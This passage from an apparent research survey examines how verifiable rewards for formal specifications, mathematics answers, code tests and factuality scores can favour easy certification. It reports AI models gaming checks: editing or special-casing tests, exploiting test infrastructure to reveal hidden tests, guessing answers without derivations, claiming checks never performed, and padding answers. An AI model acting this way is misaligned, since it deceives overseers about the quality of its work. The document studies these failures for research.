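A reference specification sets a minimum strength. In *Re:Form*, a specification that matches the reference earns the same reward as one that goes beyond it, so the weakening argument applies again above that minimum. If the reference for the maximum task required only a non-negative result, the model could earn full reward by writing the same thing. Claude wrote the references in *Re:Form*, and Dafny checked that they were true of the code but not that they were complete. A new problem may have no reference.

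Comparing a specification with its reference can also go wrong. Yan and colleagues show a program that searches a square grid for a princess and returns her position. The reference requires the position to be inside the grid and to contain the princess. They describe a specification from a model trained on the combined reward as strictly stronger than the reference, because it also covers a grid with no princess, where the program returns (−1, −1). But as printed, the specification has one condition for when both coordinates are −1 and another for when neither is. Neither condition applies to (−1, 3), so the specification allows that answer, which the reference forbids.

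Theorems pose a more basic problem, because any two true theorems imply each other in the ordinary logical sense. In an example from Jana and colleagues, the reference theorem is that n + 0 = n for every n, and a model proves only that 3 + 0 = 3. Automatic tactics can prove either statement on its own, so they can also prove that each implies the other, and the special case appears to match. AIProver therefore usually rejects a match if the tactics can prove either theorem without the other. The test works only when the tactics are strong enough to connect two versions of a theorem but too weak to prove them outright.

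Running a postcondition on outputs known to be right or wrong tests it without a reference specification. Post2Exe, a method from the VeriContest benchmark, turns the postcondition into a program and checks that it accepts the right outputs and rejects the wrong ones. For the list [5, 3, 7], the postcondition "the result is not negative" fails because it accepts the wrong output 0.

Vempaty and colleagues applied this method to 1,316 samples from their own pipeline that had verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 (40.7%) also passed the checks on their specifications, which included a comparison of preconditions. Hidden tests could not have revealed these failures, because they run the code and don't check the specification. Some of the failures may not be weaknesses, since the precondition check requires equivalence and could reject a precondition for being too broad.

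Post2Exe can find only the gaps that its wrong outputs expose. Suppose the postcondition for a maximum function requires that nothing in the list be larger than the result, but not that the result be in the list. For the list [5, 3, 7], it correctly rejects the wrong outputs 0, 3 and 5. Only a wrong output above 7, such as 9, would reveal the missing condition. The method also needs someone to supply right and wrong outputs, which is easy for programming exercises but not for a theorem about infinitely many cases.

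Model judges need neither references nor test outputs, and they can compare a formal statement directly with the English request. But they make basic mistakes. While preparing training data, Jana and colleagues had another model translate theorems that had no Lean reference, and used a specialized judge, FormalRx, to assess the translations. In 70 of them, the conclusion was just "True", which made the theorem trivial. The judge accepted 10 of those. Of the translations that compiled, a separate automatic check in Lean classed 48% as degenerate.

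Asking a judge several times, as Yang and colleagues did, reduces random errors but does little about a mistake the judge makes consistently. To evaluate AIProver, Jana and colleagues used two models. Each usually compared the Lean statement with a formal original in another language, and an English translation of the Lean statement with the English original. Any rejection was final. This makes it harder for a wrong statement to pass, but the two models may still share a misunderstanding. If a judge's verdict were the reward, a model could learn to write the kind of empty statement the judge reliably accepts.

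## Mathematics rewarded by the final answer

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, RLVR bases the reward only on whether the model's final answer matches it, not on the working. This requires neither a formal statement nor a judge.

Rewarding the final answer could favour easy certification in two ways. A model might learn to reach the answer without the reasoning the problem calls for, for instance by guessing a formula and checking it on small cases. Training might also improve the model mostly on problems it can already solve.

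### Right answers without a derivation

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) calls the first problem "solution hacking". Under its definition, a solution hacks if it reaches the correct final answer but, at an essential step, replaces the reasoning that the problem targets with a shortcut that experts would not accept. An unusual method is fine if it establishes the answer, but showing that a guess fits some of the conditions is not enough.

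In one problem, the task was to find the length of the longest closed tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. A model wrote that the maximum for 2m points is known to be 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this formula for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. Its solution included no argument that a longer tour is impossible.

Other cases are more debatable. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked which six consecutive primes multiply to produce it. The model took the sixth root (about 200,162), listed the primes nearby, and multiplied sets of six until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because a numerical search replaced the intended number theory. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so a match proves that the answer is right, which is enough for someone who only wants the primes.

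To measure how common shortcuts are, Ren and colleagues used a panel of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The models were given the problem and the solution but not the answer key, and flagged shortcuts by majority vote. When one of the three had written the solution, only the other two voted, and both had to agree to flag it. On 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs, the panel agreed with the experts about 75% of the time. It caught 61% of the shortcuts the experts found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions.

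The panel then audited 3,528 solutions by eleven models to olympiad-level and harder problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The table counts shortcuts whether they led to right or wrong answers, except in the fourth column.

| Model | Correct answers | Shortcuts, all solutions | Shortcuts, correct answers only | Shortcuts, all mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 26% |
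| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 28% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.7% | 17.8% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 28% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 20.5% | 19.5% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 50.3% | 28.8% | 61% |
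| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 71% |

Ren and colleagues describe these rates as lower bounds because the panel misses more shortcuts than it wrongly reports. But at the error rates above, the panel would overstate the share of shortcuts whenever the true share was below about 30%. A separate estimate does support their view. When they corrected an earlier single judge's verdicts for its known errors, the share of shortcuts in mathematics rose from 31% to about 37% for three of the models.

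In mathematics, the panel flagged shortcuts in 0.5% of solutions to textbook-level problems, 38.3% at contest level and 41.3% on problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields.

Checking the final answer does not by itself favour shortcuts. If shortcuts passed more often than derivations, they would make up a larger share of correct answers than of all solutions. Their share of correct answers is smaller for eight of the eleven models and nearly the same for the other three. GPT-4.1's shortcuts reached the right answer about 7% of the time, and its other solutions about 14%. But models probably take shortcuts mostly on problems they find difficult, which lowers the success rate of shortcuts in this comparison. The effect on training depends on which approach passes more often on the same problem.

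Ren and colleagues also told three of the models not to use shortcuts and let them decline a problem instead. In mathematics, the strictest version of this prompt cut the share of shortcuts from 32.4% to 8.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.8% to 44.0%. The share of problems answered correctly without a shortcut hardly changed, from 41.8% to 40.6%. This suggests that the models used most of the successful shortcuts on problems where they could not produce a derivation. A milder version of the prompt raised the share answered correctly without a shortcut to 44.6%, so the models could sometimes have given a proper derivation and did not.

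### Does the reward cause the shortcuts?

Ren and colleagues conjecture that RLVR makes guess-and-check a rational policy, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether it was derived or guessed, and guessing is always better than giving up. They do not claim to have shown that RLVR causes the behaviour.

The argument is right about giving up, since a blank answer gets no reward. But a model can also attempt a derivation, and the reward favours whichever approach reaches the right answer more often. Shortcuts should therefore become more common on problems whose answers the model can guess and check but not derive. The audit fits this prediction. The panel flagged 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are mostly formulas, and 42% on the mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues treat the pattern as only suggestive.

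The share of shortcuts does not rise steadily across successive versions of a model. With one outside judge for each family, it fell from 49.5% for GPT-5.1 to 37.0% for GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in version 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in version 4.8. Developers change many things besides the reward between versions, so these figures neither confirm nor refute the conjecture.

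The best controlled evidence comes from an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then rewarded it for reaching the right final letter in the correct format, without checking whether the steps obeyed the rules. On the harder problems, the full solution was too long for the model's output limit, so the model had to skip steps. It could do this validly, by combining several rules into one, or invalidly.

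GRPO mostly taught the model valid skips and kept invalid ones rare. Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a second copy of the model only to imitate its own accepted answers, and it made many more invalid skips. Imitation reinforces every step in an accepted answer, including an invalid step that happened to do no harm. GRPO also makes a step less likely if it appears more often in failed answers to the same problem than in successful ones.

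A reward for the final answer can thus improve reasoning that nobody checks. But the result may not carry over to guess-and-check in mathematics. The model in this experiment could not see the target letter, so it had no way to test a guess, whereas many mathematics problems include conditions that a model can use to test its guesses.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) read the working behind correct answers to grade-school problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model gave sound working at least once for 24 of the 25 such problems it had solved, and the RLVR-trained model did so for 23 of its 25. This test is lenient, because a problem passes with one sound solution even if the other correct answers were lucky guesses. Tu and colleagues cite work in which the gains from RLVR often look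 larger when an answer counts only if its working is also valid, which would be surprising if training mainly taught models to guess.

### Why hard problems teach a model less

GRPO converts each reward r_i in a group of answers into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. If one of eight answers is right, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group.

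The signal is uneven across problems because it depends on the chance of a mixed group, which the section on Dafny derived. With eight samples, a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gives a signal in 7.7% of groups, compared with 99.2% for a problem it solves half the time. Dividing by the standard deviation compensates a little, since a rare success gets a larger advantage, but the sum of the positive advantages is still about 18 times as large on average for the problem solved half the time.

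The model learns unevenly here, but it isn't choosing to avoid hard problems, because the developer picks the problems and the model cannot swap a hard one for an easy one. A group in which every attempt fails leaves the model unchanged, so it doesn't teach the model to stop trying. A problem that the model solves 99% of the time also gives a signal in only 7.7% of groups, because a group in which every attempt succeeds has no variation either. GRPO therefore concentrates on problems of medium difficulty, and these change as the model improves.

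Developers can also change the training method. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes a fixed advantage of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, so that when every answer in a group is wrong, training pushes the model away from those answers. It proves that this push raises the chance of at least one success in a group. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) instead gives the model the opening of a worked solution to a hard problem, long enough that the model sometimes finishes correctly.

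### Does training narrow what a model can solve?

Neglecting hard problems would be more serious if training also made a model unable to solve problems it once could. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@256 measures what a model can solve with many attempts.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad-level collection, and tested it on 821 others.

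| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Accuracy almost tripled, but the model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Both can happen because rare successes count for much more in pass@256 than in pass@1. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256. If training reduces the rate to once in 1,000, that chance falls to 23%, while pass@1 on the problem drops by less than one percentage point.

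Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in other model families, in coding problems and in problems with images. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, an RLVR-trained model given many attempts solved 19, all among the 23 that the original model had solved. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach but does not give it new ones.

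In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) traced part of the narrowing to a bias in GRPO towards correct proofs that the model was already likely to produce. They used GRPO to train a model on 9,600 theorems in Lean, with 32 attempts at each. On held-out theorems, the trained model did better than the original with few attempts and worse with 512. Training almost never made the rarest correct proofs more likely.

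Their remedy cuts the reward for the most probable proof in a group by a quarter, and for rarer ones by less. The untrained model solved 7,707 of the training theorems, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 7,860, and the one trained with both the remedy and a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model solved 8,023. Training made a single pass through the theorems, so each was new to the model when it was attempted. On its own, the stronger penalty stopped the decline at large numbers of attempts but brought little improvement.

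Others argue that the training runs were too short or badly set up. Tu and colleagues describe ProRL, which trains for much longer with periodic resets and improves the model most on tasks where the original struggles. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that ProRL kept expanding what the model could do on some difficult tasks but plateaued on others.

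A stronger case for new abilities comes from puzzles in an invented programming language. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) chose a family of puzzles that a small Qwen3 model never solved in 128 attempts. Plain GRPO made no progress, as the formula predicts. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test passed, and later rewarded only full solutions. After that switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly until it solved all the held-out ones. In the string-rewriting experiment, the original model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

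On ordinary mathematics, results from 2026 are closer to Yue and colleagues' account. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model got right only after training. The original model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts. In a separate run, 2,000 further training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper describes as a modest gain in reasoning.

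*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it in 256, so further training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In the paper's run on the MATH training set, going from 5 passes through the data to 20 raised pass@1 on two hard benchmarks only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

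Chen and colleagues also tracked individual problems. The trained model solved some that the original had failed in all 256 attempts, but failed more that the original had solved, so the gains were not visible in the total. When they updated the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's level on difficult benchmarks. The model was able to learn from these failed attempts probably because wrong answers received a reward of −1.

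A model may lose the habit of starting certain solutions more than the ability to finish them. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to hit a target, because a program can list every solution. Between steps 25 and 450 of a GRPO run, pass@1 rose from 12.1% to 42.9% and pass@256 fell from 75.0% to 62.1%. In a second run with PPO, a related algorithm, the trained model completed solutions with rarely used openings only 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, it completed 21.2%, compared with 11.3% for an earlier version given the same help, so training had improved its ability to finish these solutions while making it less likely to start them.

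The PPO run also shows that the measured effect of training depends on the baseline. Pass@256 was 22.8% before training, 59.6% at step 50 and 38.5% at the end, so the final model could solve a narrower range of problems than at step 50 but a wider range than before training. Much of the early rise may reflect learning the required answer format, which the untrained model rarely used.

The evidence therefore suggests that many RLVR runs reduce variety, though longer or better-designed training can sometimes avoid this. It does not show that models move to easier tasks, because the trained models were still answering the problems they received. The strongest models of 2026 do not stick to easy problems either. In the shortcut audit, Kimi K3 gave a correct answer with no flagged shortcut on 41.7% of the hard problems, and GPT-6 Astra settled the research problem Erdős-1.

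### Rewards for whole proofs

Ren and colleagues suggest that if their conjecture is right, training should penalize bad reasoning as well as wrong answers. Requiring proofs in Lean does this strictly. The formula for the longest tour would earn no reward until the model proved that no tour is longer. The search for six primes could still pass, since it can be turned into a valid proof. Rewarding proofs therefore rules out invalid reasoning but does not make a model use the method the problem's author intended.

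Most mathematics is written in prose rather than in Lean. DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from the grades that a trained verifier gave to whole prose proofs. Whether such a reward reduces shortcuts depends on how often the verifier accepts them.

Ren and colleagues did not use the audit panel for training, but its error rates allow a rough estimate of how doing so would affect the incentive to take shortcuts. The panel accepted 83% of the sound solutions and 39% of the shortcuts. Suppose that, on some problem, a shortcut gives the model the right answer 40% of the time. If only the final answer counts, derivations earn more reward on average when they succeed more than 40% of the time. If the panel must also accept the solution, that threshold drops to about 19%. The incentive to take shortcuts would weaken but would remain on the problems where the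 model finds derivation hardest.

Checking individual steps doesn't fully solve the problem either. A numerical search can be free of errors at every step and still not derive the answer. When Ren and colleagues tested a step-by-step checker on solutions that reached the correct answer, it passed 15% of the shortcuts and flagged 53% of the sound solutions, often for small mistakes.

An earlier version of the audit of whole solutions had a predictable weakness too. It tended to accept writing that looked rigorous. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this claim, but an expert found that the number was 23² × 1,867. A model trained on such verdicts could get more reward by reporting checks it had never carried out.

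## Code rewarded by passing tests

Most software is never formally verified, so developers check it with unit tests, each covering one piece of code. As with final answers in mathematics, training on test results rewards a model for the result, regardless of how the code produced it.

*Research Update* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes a task to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting any visible character, such as an emoji stored as several codes. The 26 test cases cover ten kinds of input, including empty text, negative positions, and text in Hindi and Chinese. They would catch a function that cut an emoji in half, but not missing documentation, a layout that breaks the project's rules, or a bug that affects only inputs outside the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's version includes a special case for text with zero characters, right after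 a line that always sets the count to at least 1. The special case can never run, so no test can fail because of it, but a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts, might well ask for its removal.

Developers often hide some tests from the model while it writes the code. This makes it hard for the model to tailor its code to the inputs in those tests, but hidden tests don't check documentation or style any better than visible ones do.

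The gradient in the opening section shifts a model towards an easy option only if that option passes more often than the hard one, so it predicts which of these faults training will encourage. Working code passes tests equally often with or without documentation, so training neither encourages nor discourages documentation, unless writing it takes up output that the model needs for debugging. Training does encourage functions that recognize the tested inputs and return the expected results, if such functions pass more often than the model's general solutions. Incomplete work that happens to pass is therefore a different problem from code written for the tests alone.

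### What reviewers found in passing code

In a 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, each of which had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours. Claude could not see the tests, and 38% (±19 percentage points) of its attempts passed them. METR's staff then reviewed 15 attempts, each at a different task, and judged none of them ready to merge into the project. The table shows how many attempts had each type of problem.

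| Problem | Failed the tests (11 attempts) | Passed the tests (4 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Faults in the core function were much less common in code that passed the tests than in code that failed. Other faults were about equally common in both, as one would expect if the tests don't check for them, though four passing attempts are a very small sample. METR estimated that fixing the passing attempts would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original maintainers had spent writing a typical solution.

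METR (2026) followed this with a larger study, in which project maintainers reviewed patches (proposed code changes) without being told which came from an AI. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from software projects, each with tests for the fix. The AI-written patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

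Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. Judging from the average scores, the maintainers would have merged about 37% of those. When METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides the AI merge rates by 0.68 and concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After this adjustment, merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below test scores.

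The adjustment is rough because the human baseline comes from only 47 patches. The true baseline could plausibly lie anywhere from 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted acceptance rate for passing AI patches anywhere from 67% to 46%. The gap also varied from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer supplied all the verdicts. The study is best read as a measure of the models' first drafts, since they had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise a patch after comments. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the problems.

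Maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests mainly because they were verbose or violated the project's standards, broke other code, or did not resolve the issue at all. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in quality, so quality can improve even when the tests do not measure it.

The study gives no sign that passing code got worse with newer models, although test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. This gap grows whenever more patches pass, even if their quality stays the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 issues, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on 63. If maintainers had accepted 55% of each model's passing patches, on the adjusted scale, the gap would have widened from 14 points to 30 in the 15 months between them, or about 12 points a year.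 The measured gap widened slightly more slowly, and METR considers that widening weak evidence anyway because it depends on which models are included.

The same caution applies to a jump in serious faults between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Maintainers found more patches from the newer model that passed the tests without resolving the issue, but 21 more of its patches had passed the tests, so there were more that could have this fault.

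### Code written for the tests alone

The models in these two studies did not see the tests that graded them, so the faults reviewers found were mostly incomplete work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests so that no honest solution could pass, to find out whether models will write code just to satisfy a test.

One task is to write a function that counts the whole numbers in a range that are divisible by k and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20 with k = 3, the answer is 2, because 12 and 18 qualify and 15 does not. In the altered test, the correct answer is replaced with 3. A model can pass only by violating the description, for instance by returning 3 for these inputs. Zhong and colleagues call such changes "one-off". Their "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a second one that requires a different result for the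 same input.

ImpossibleBench made impossible versions of tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems. The models could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, but were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks on LiveCodeBench. The models also had more tools on SWE-bench, so the difference between the two benchmarks can't be attributed to harder problems alone.

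Some of these passes are tampering, as the opening section uses the term, because the model edited the tests. Others are easier substitutes. A model could recognize a test's inputs and return the expected values, change a function's result depending on how many times the test had called it, or return an object that compares as equal to anything. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used all of these methods on the conflicting tasks and mostly wrote special cases on the one-off tasks.

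Faulty tasks could excuse some of this, because tests often record what a project's developers want more precisely than the description does, and a model might reasonably treat an odd test as a correction. That excuse is much weaker for the conflicting tasks, because no ordinary function returns two different results for the same input. The loosest instructions also told the model to "pass all tests", which is close to asking for the substitute. But GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 still passed more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks when the instructions left out this phrase.

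Stricter instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. In a separate experiment, the model could submit a phrase to end the task and ask for human help. The table shows the effect on GPT-5.

| Change | Conflicting tasks from | Passed before | Passed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
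| A way to ask for help | SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |

GPT-5 could evidently recognize many of the conflicts, and often passed the tests only because it had no better way to finish. The option to ask for help reduced passes much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut passes to nearly zero for the models tested, but it also lowered their scores on the original tasks, where feedback from tests helps with honest work. Making the tests read-only preserved that feedback and stopped models from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases to pass them.

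These rates can't be assumed to hold for ordinary programming, where a correct solution can pass. But some ordinary tasks are unintentionally close to impossible. OpenAI points out that tests taken from real code changes can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. In the maintainer study, METR found that the tests had rejected a good patch on one of the 27 issues it checked. A model that was trained on such a task and could see the tests would earn full reward for special-casing them and none for a good general solution.

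Newer models still exploit tests. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected rate of cheating of any public model it had evaluated with its standard agent software. On one task the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and on another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Hiding tests helps only if the model cannot find them. METR's result cannot be compared with GPT-5's 76%, because METR's tasks could be solved honestly and it counts any exploited bug or forbidden strategy as cheating. METR also notes that the prompts in its software may affect how often a model cheats.

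### Whether test rewards cause these habits

METR's reviews and *ImpossibleBench* examined finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of test rewards from the rest of a model's training. Comparing models does not isolate that effect either. *ImpossibleBench* found that more capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, which would be consistent with learning to cheat from test rewards. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Developers may have trained the newer models specifically not to cheat, or fixed the tests used in training.

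Selection can matter here too, even when the model doesn't change. Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across models from 80% to 83% on ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks. As in Aletheia's loop, each failed honest attempt gives the model another chance to submit something easier.

The SWE-Proof experiment, described in the section on Dafny, comes closer to testing the effect of training. After training with a reward that included test results, the model resolved more unseen issues, as measured by the projects' hidden tests. This improvement is good evidence that the model did not simply memorize the training tests. But hidden tests cannot show whether a maintainer would have found the patches it wrote after training better or worse, for the same reasons as in METR's studies.

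A direct experiment would train one copy of a model on the few visible tests that came with each task, and another copy on much larger hidden suites for the same tasks. Maintainers would review patches from both copies and from the untrained model without knowing which model wrote each patch, and all three would attempt a set of impossible tasks. If only the copy trained on the visible tests wrote more special cases than the untrained model, the weak tests would be the cause. If both copies wrote equally poor documentation, the cause would be something that larger suites don't fix. The trains experiment used the same design for rule-finding, and a stricter check prevented the shortcut there.

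### Progress on work that tests cannot score

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in METR's evaluations, models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on tasks with checkable answers. If rewards for checkable work eroded all other abilities, models should instead be getting worse at tasks that need human judgement.

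Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes coverage by MIT Technology Review, describes two of the hard-to-score tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded the designs. Models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

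This is good evidence against the claim that training on checkable rewards keeps judgement from improving. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the rewards themselves, because developers also train models on human writing and human preferences, which could improve judgement even if test rewards hold it back. Models can also produce more good work while drifting toward answers that are easy to certify. When Yan and colleagues trained models only to write specifications that Dafny could verify, strong specifications became slightly more common while weak ones multiplied.

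The tasks are also very different from merging a patch. Designing an evaluation takes a sense of what is worth measuring, while fitting code into scikit-learn takes knowledge of its conventions, so a model could improve at one and not the other. The choice of scoring also affects how capable a model appears much more than it necessarily affects the trend. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. In its maintainer study, METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at about 50 minutes when success meant passing tests and about 8 minutes when it meant maintainer approval. The corresponding figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were lower, at 4 minutes and 2 minutes.

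Results from 2026 suggest that a gap remains between models' performance on automatically tested tasks and on real work. METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could solve, but made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on in a more open-ended research task. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. For code, the most useful follow-up would be to repeat the maintainer study with these newer models and see whether the share of passing patches that maintainers accept has risen above 37%.

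## Long answers rewarded for supported claims

Developers can't check a biography by running a test suite, as they can with a program. To score long factual answers automatically, they have a language model split each answer into separate claims and check each one against sources. Training on that score rewards a model for making claims that are easy to confirm, which may not be the claims the reader needs.

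### From an answer to a reward

In VeriScore, a common scoring tool, a language model extracts the checkable claims from an answer, a web search collects evidence for each one, and a model checks whether the evidence supports it. If S of the answer's T claims are supported, its precision is S/T. The original version takes about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running many of the operations in parallel, which made the score fast enough to use as a reward during reinforcement learning.

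Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that a true claim gets the same label as a false one if the search finds no evidence for it. When they checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article, the article supported only two fifths of the claims that web results had supported. Training on precision therefore gives a model an incentive to state well-documented facts rather than obscure ones.

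Precision also doesn't measure how much an answer covers. The main part of Chen and colleagues' reward is S/(1 + T), where the added 1 avoids division by zero when an answer contains no claims. Here is how three invented answers to the same question would score.

| Answer | Supported claims (S) | All claims (T) | S/T | S/(1 + T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ambitious answer | 7 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
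| Three obvious truths | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| The ambitious answer plus ten true irrelevancies | 17 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.81 |

The padded answer wins, although it tells the reader nothing more about the question and still contains the three unsupported claims.

The formula also determines when one more claim is worth making. If the claim has a probability q of being supported, adding it changes the expected reward from S/(1 + T) to (S + q)/(2 + T), which is an increase exactly when

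q > S/(1 + T)

A new claim therefore raises the expected reward only if its chance of passing exceeds the answer's current score. The ambitious answer scores 64%, so adding a relevant claim with a 70% chance of support raises the expected reward. With the ten irrelevant claims included, the answer scores 81%, and adding the same relevant claim lowers the expected reward. Padding thus weakens the incentive to include relevant but uncertain claims.

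Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, saw a cruder shortcut when they rewarded a small model for explanations that a larger model judged factual. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. After the researchers added a reward for varied wording, the model began to produce incomplete explanations instead.

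### Rewarding detail and relevance as well

Chen and colleagues saw padding in their early experiments. When they asked a model who Leon Wildes is, it replied that he is an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. To discourage this, they added two terms to the reward:

S/(1 + T) + λ·log(1 + S) + μ·W

The λ term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. The μ term is meant to reward relevance and general quality. Its W is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

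They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with different values of λ and μ, and tested them on six sets of questions. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
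| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The copy with the highest precision also gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. Chen and colleagues looked at those answers and found that general statements with little bearing on the question had inflated both precision and detail. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate by almost 11 points.

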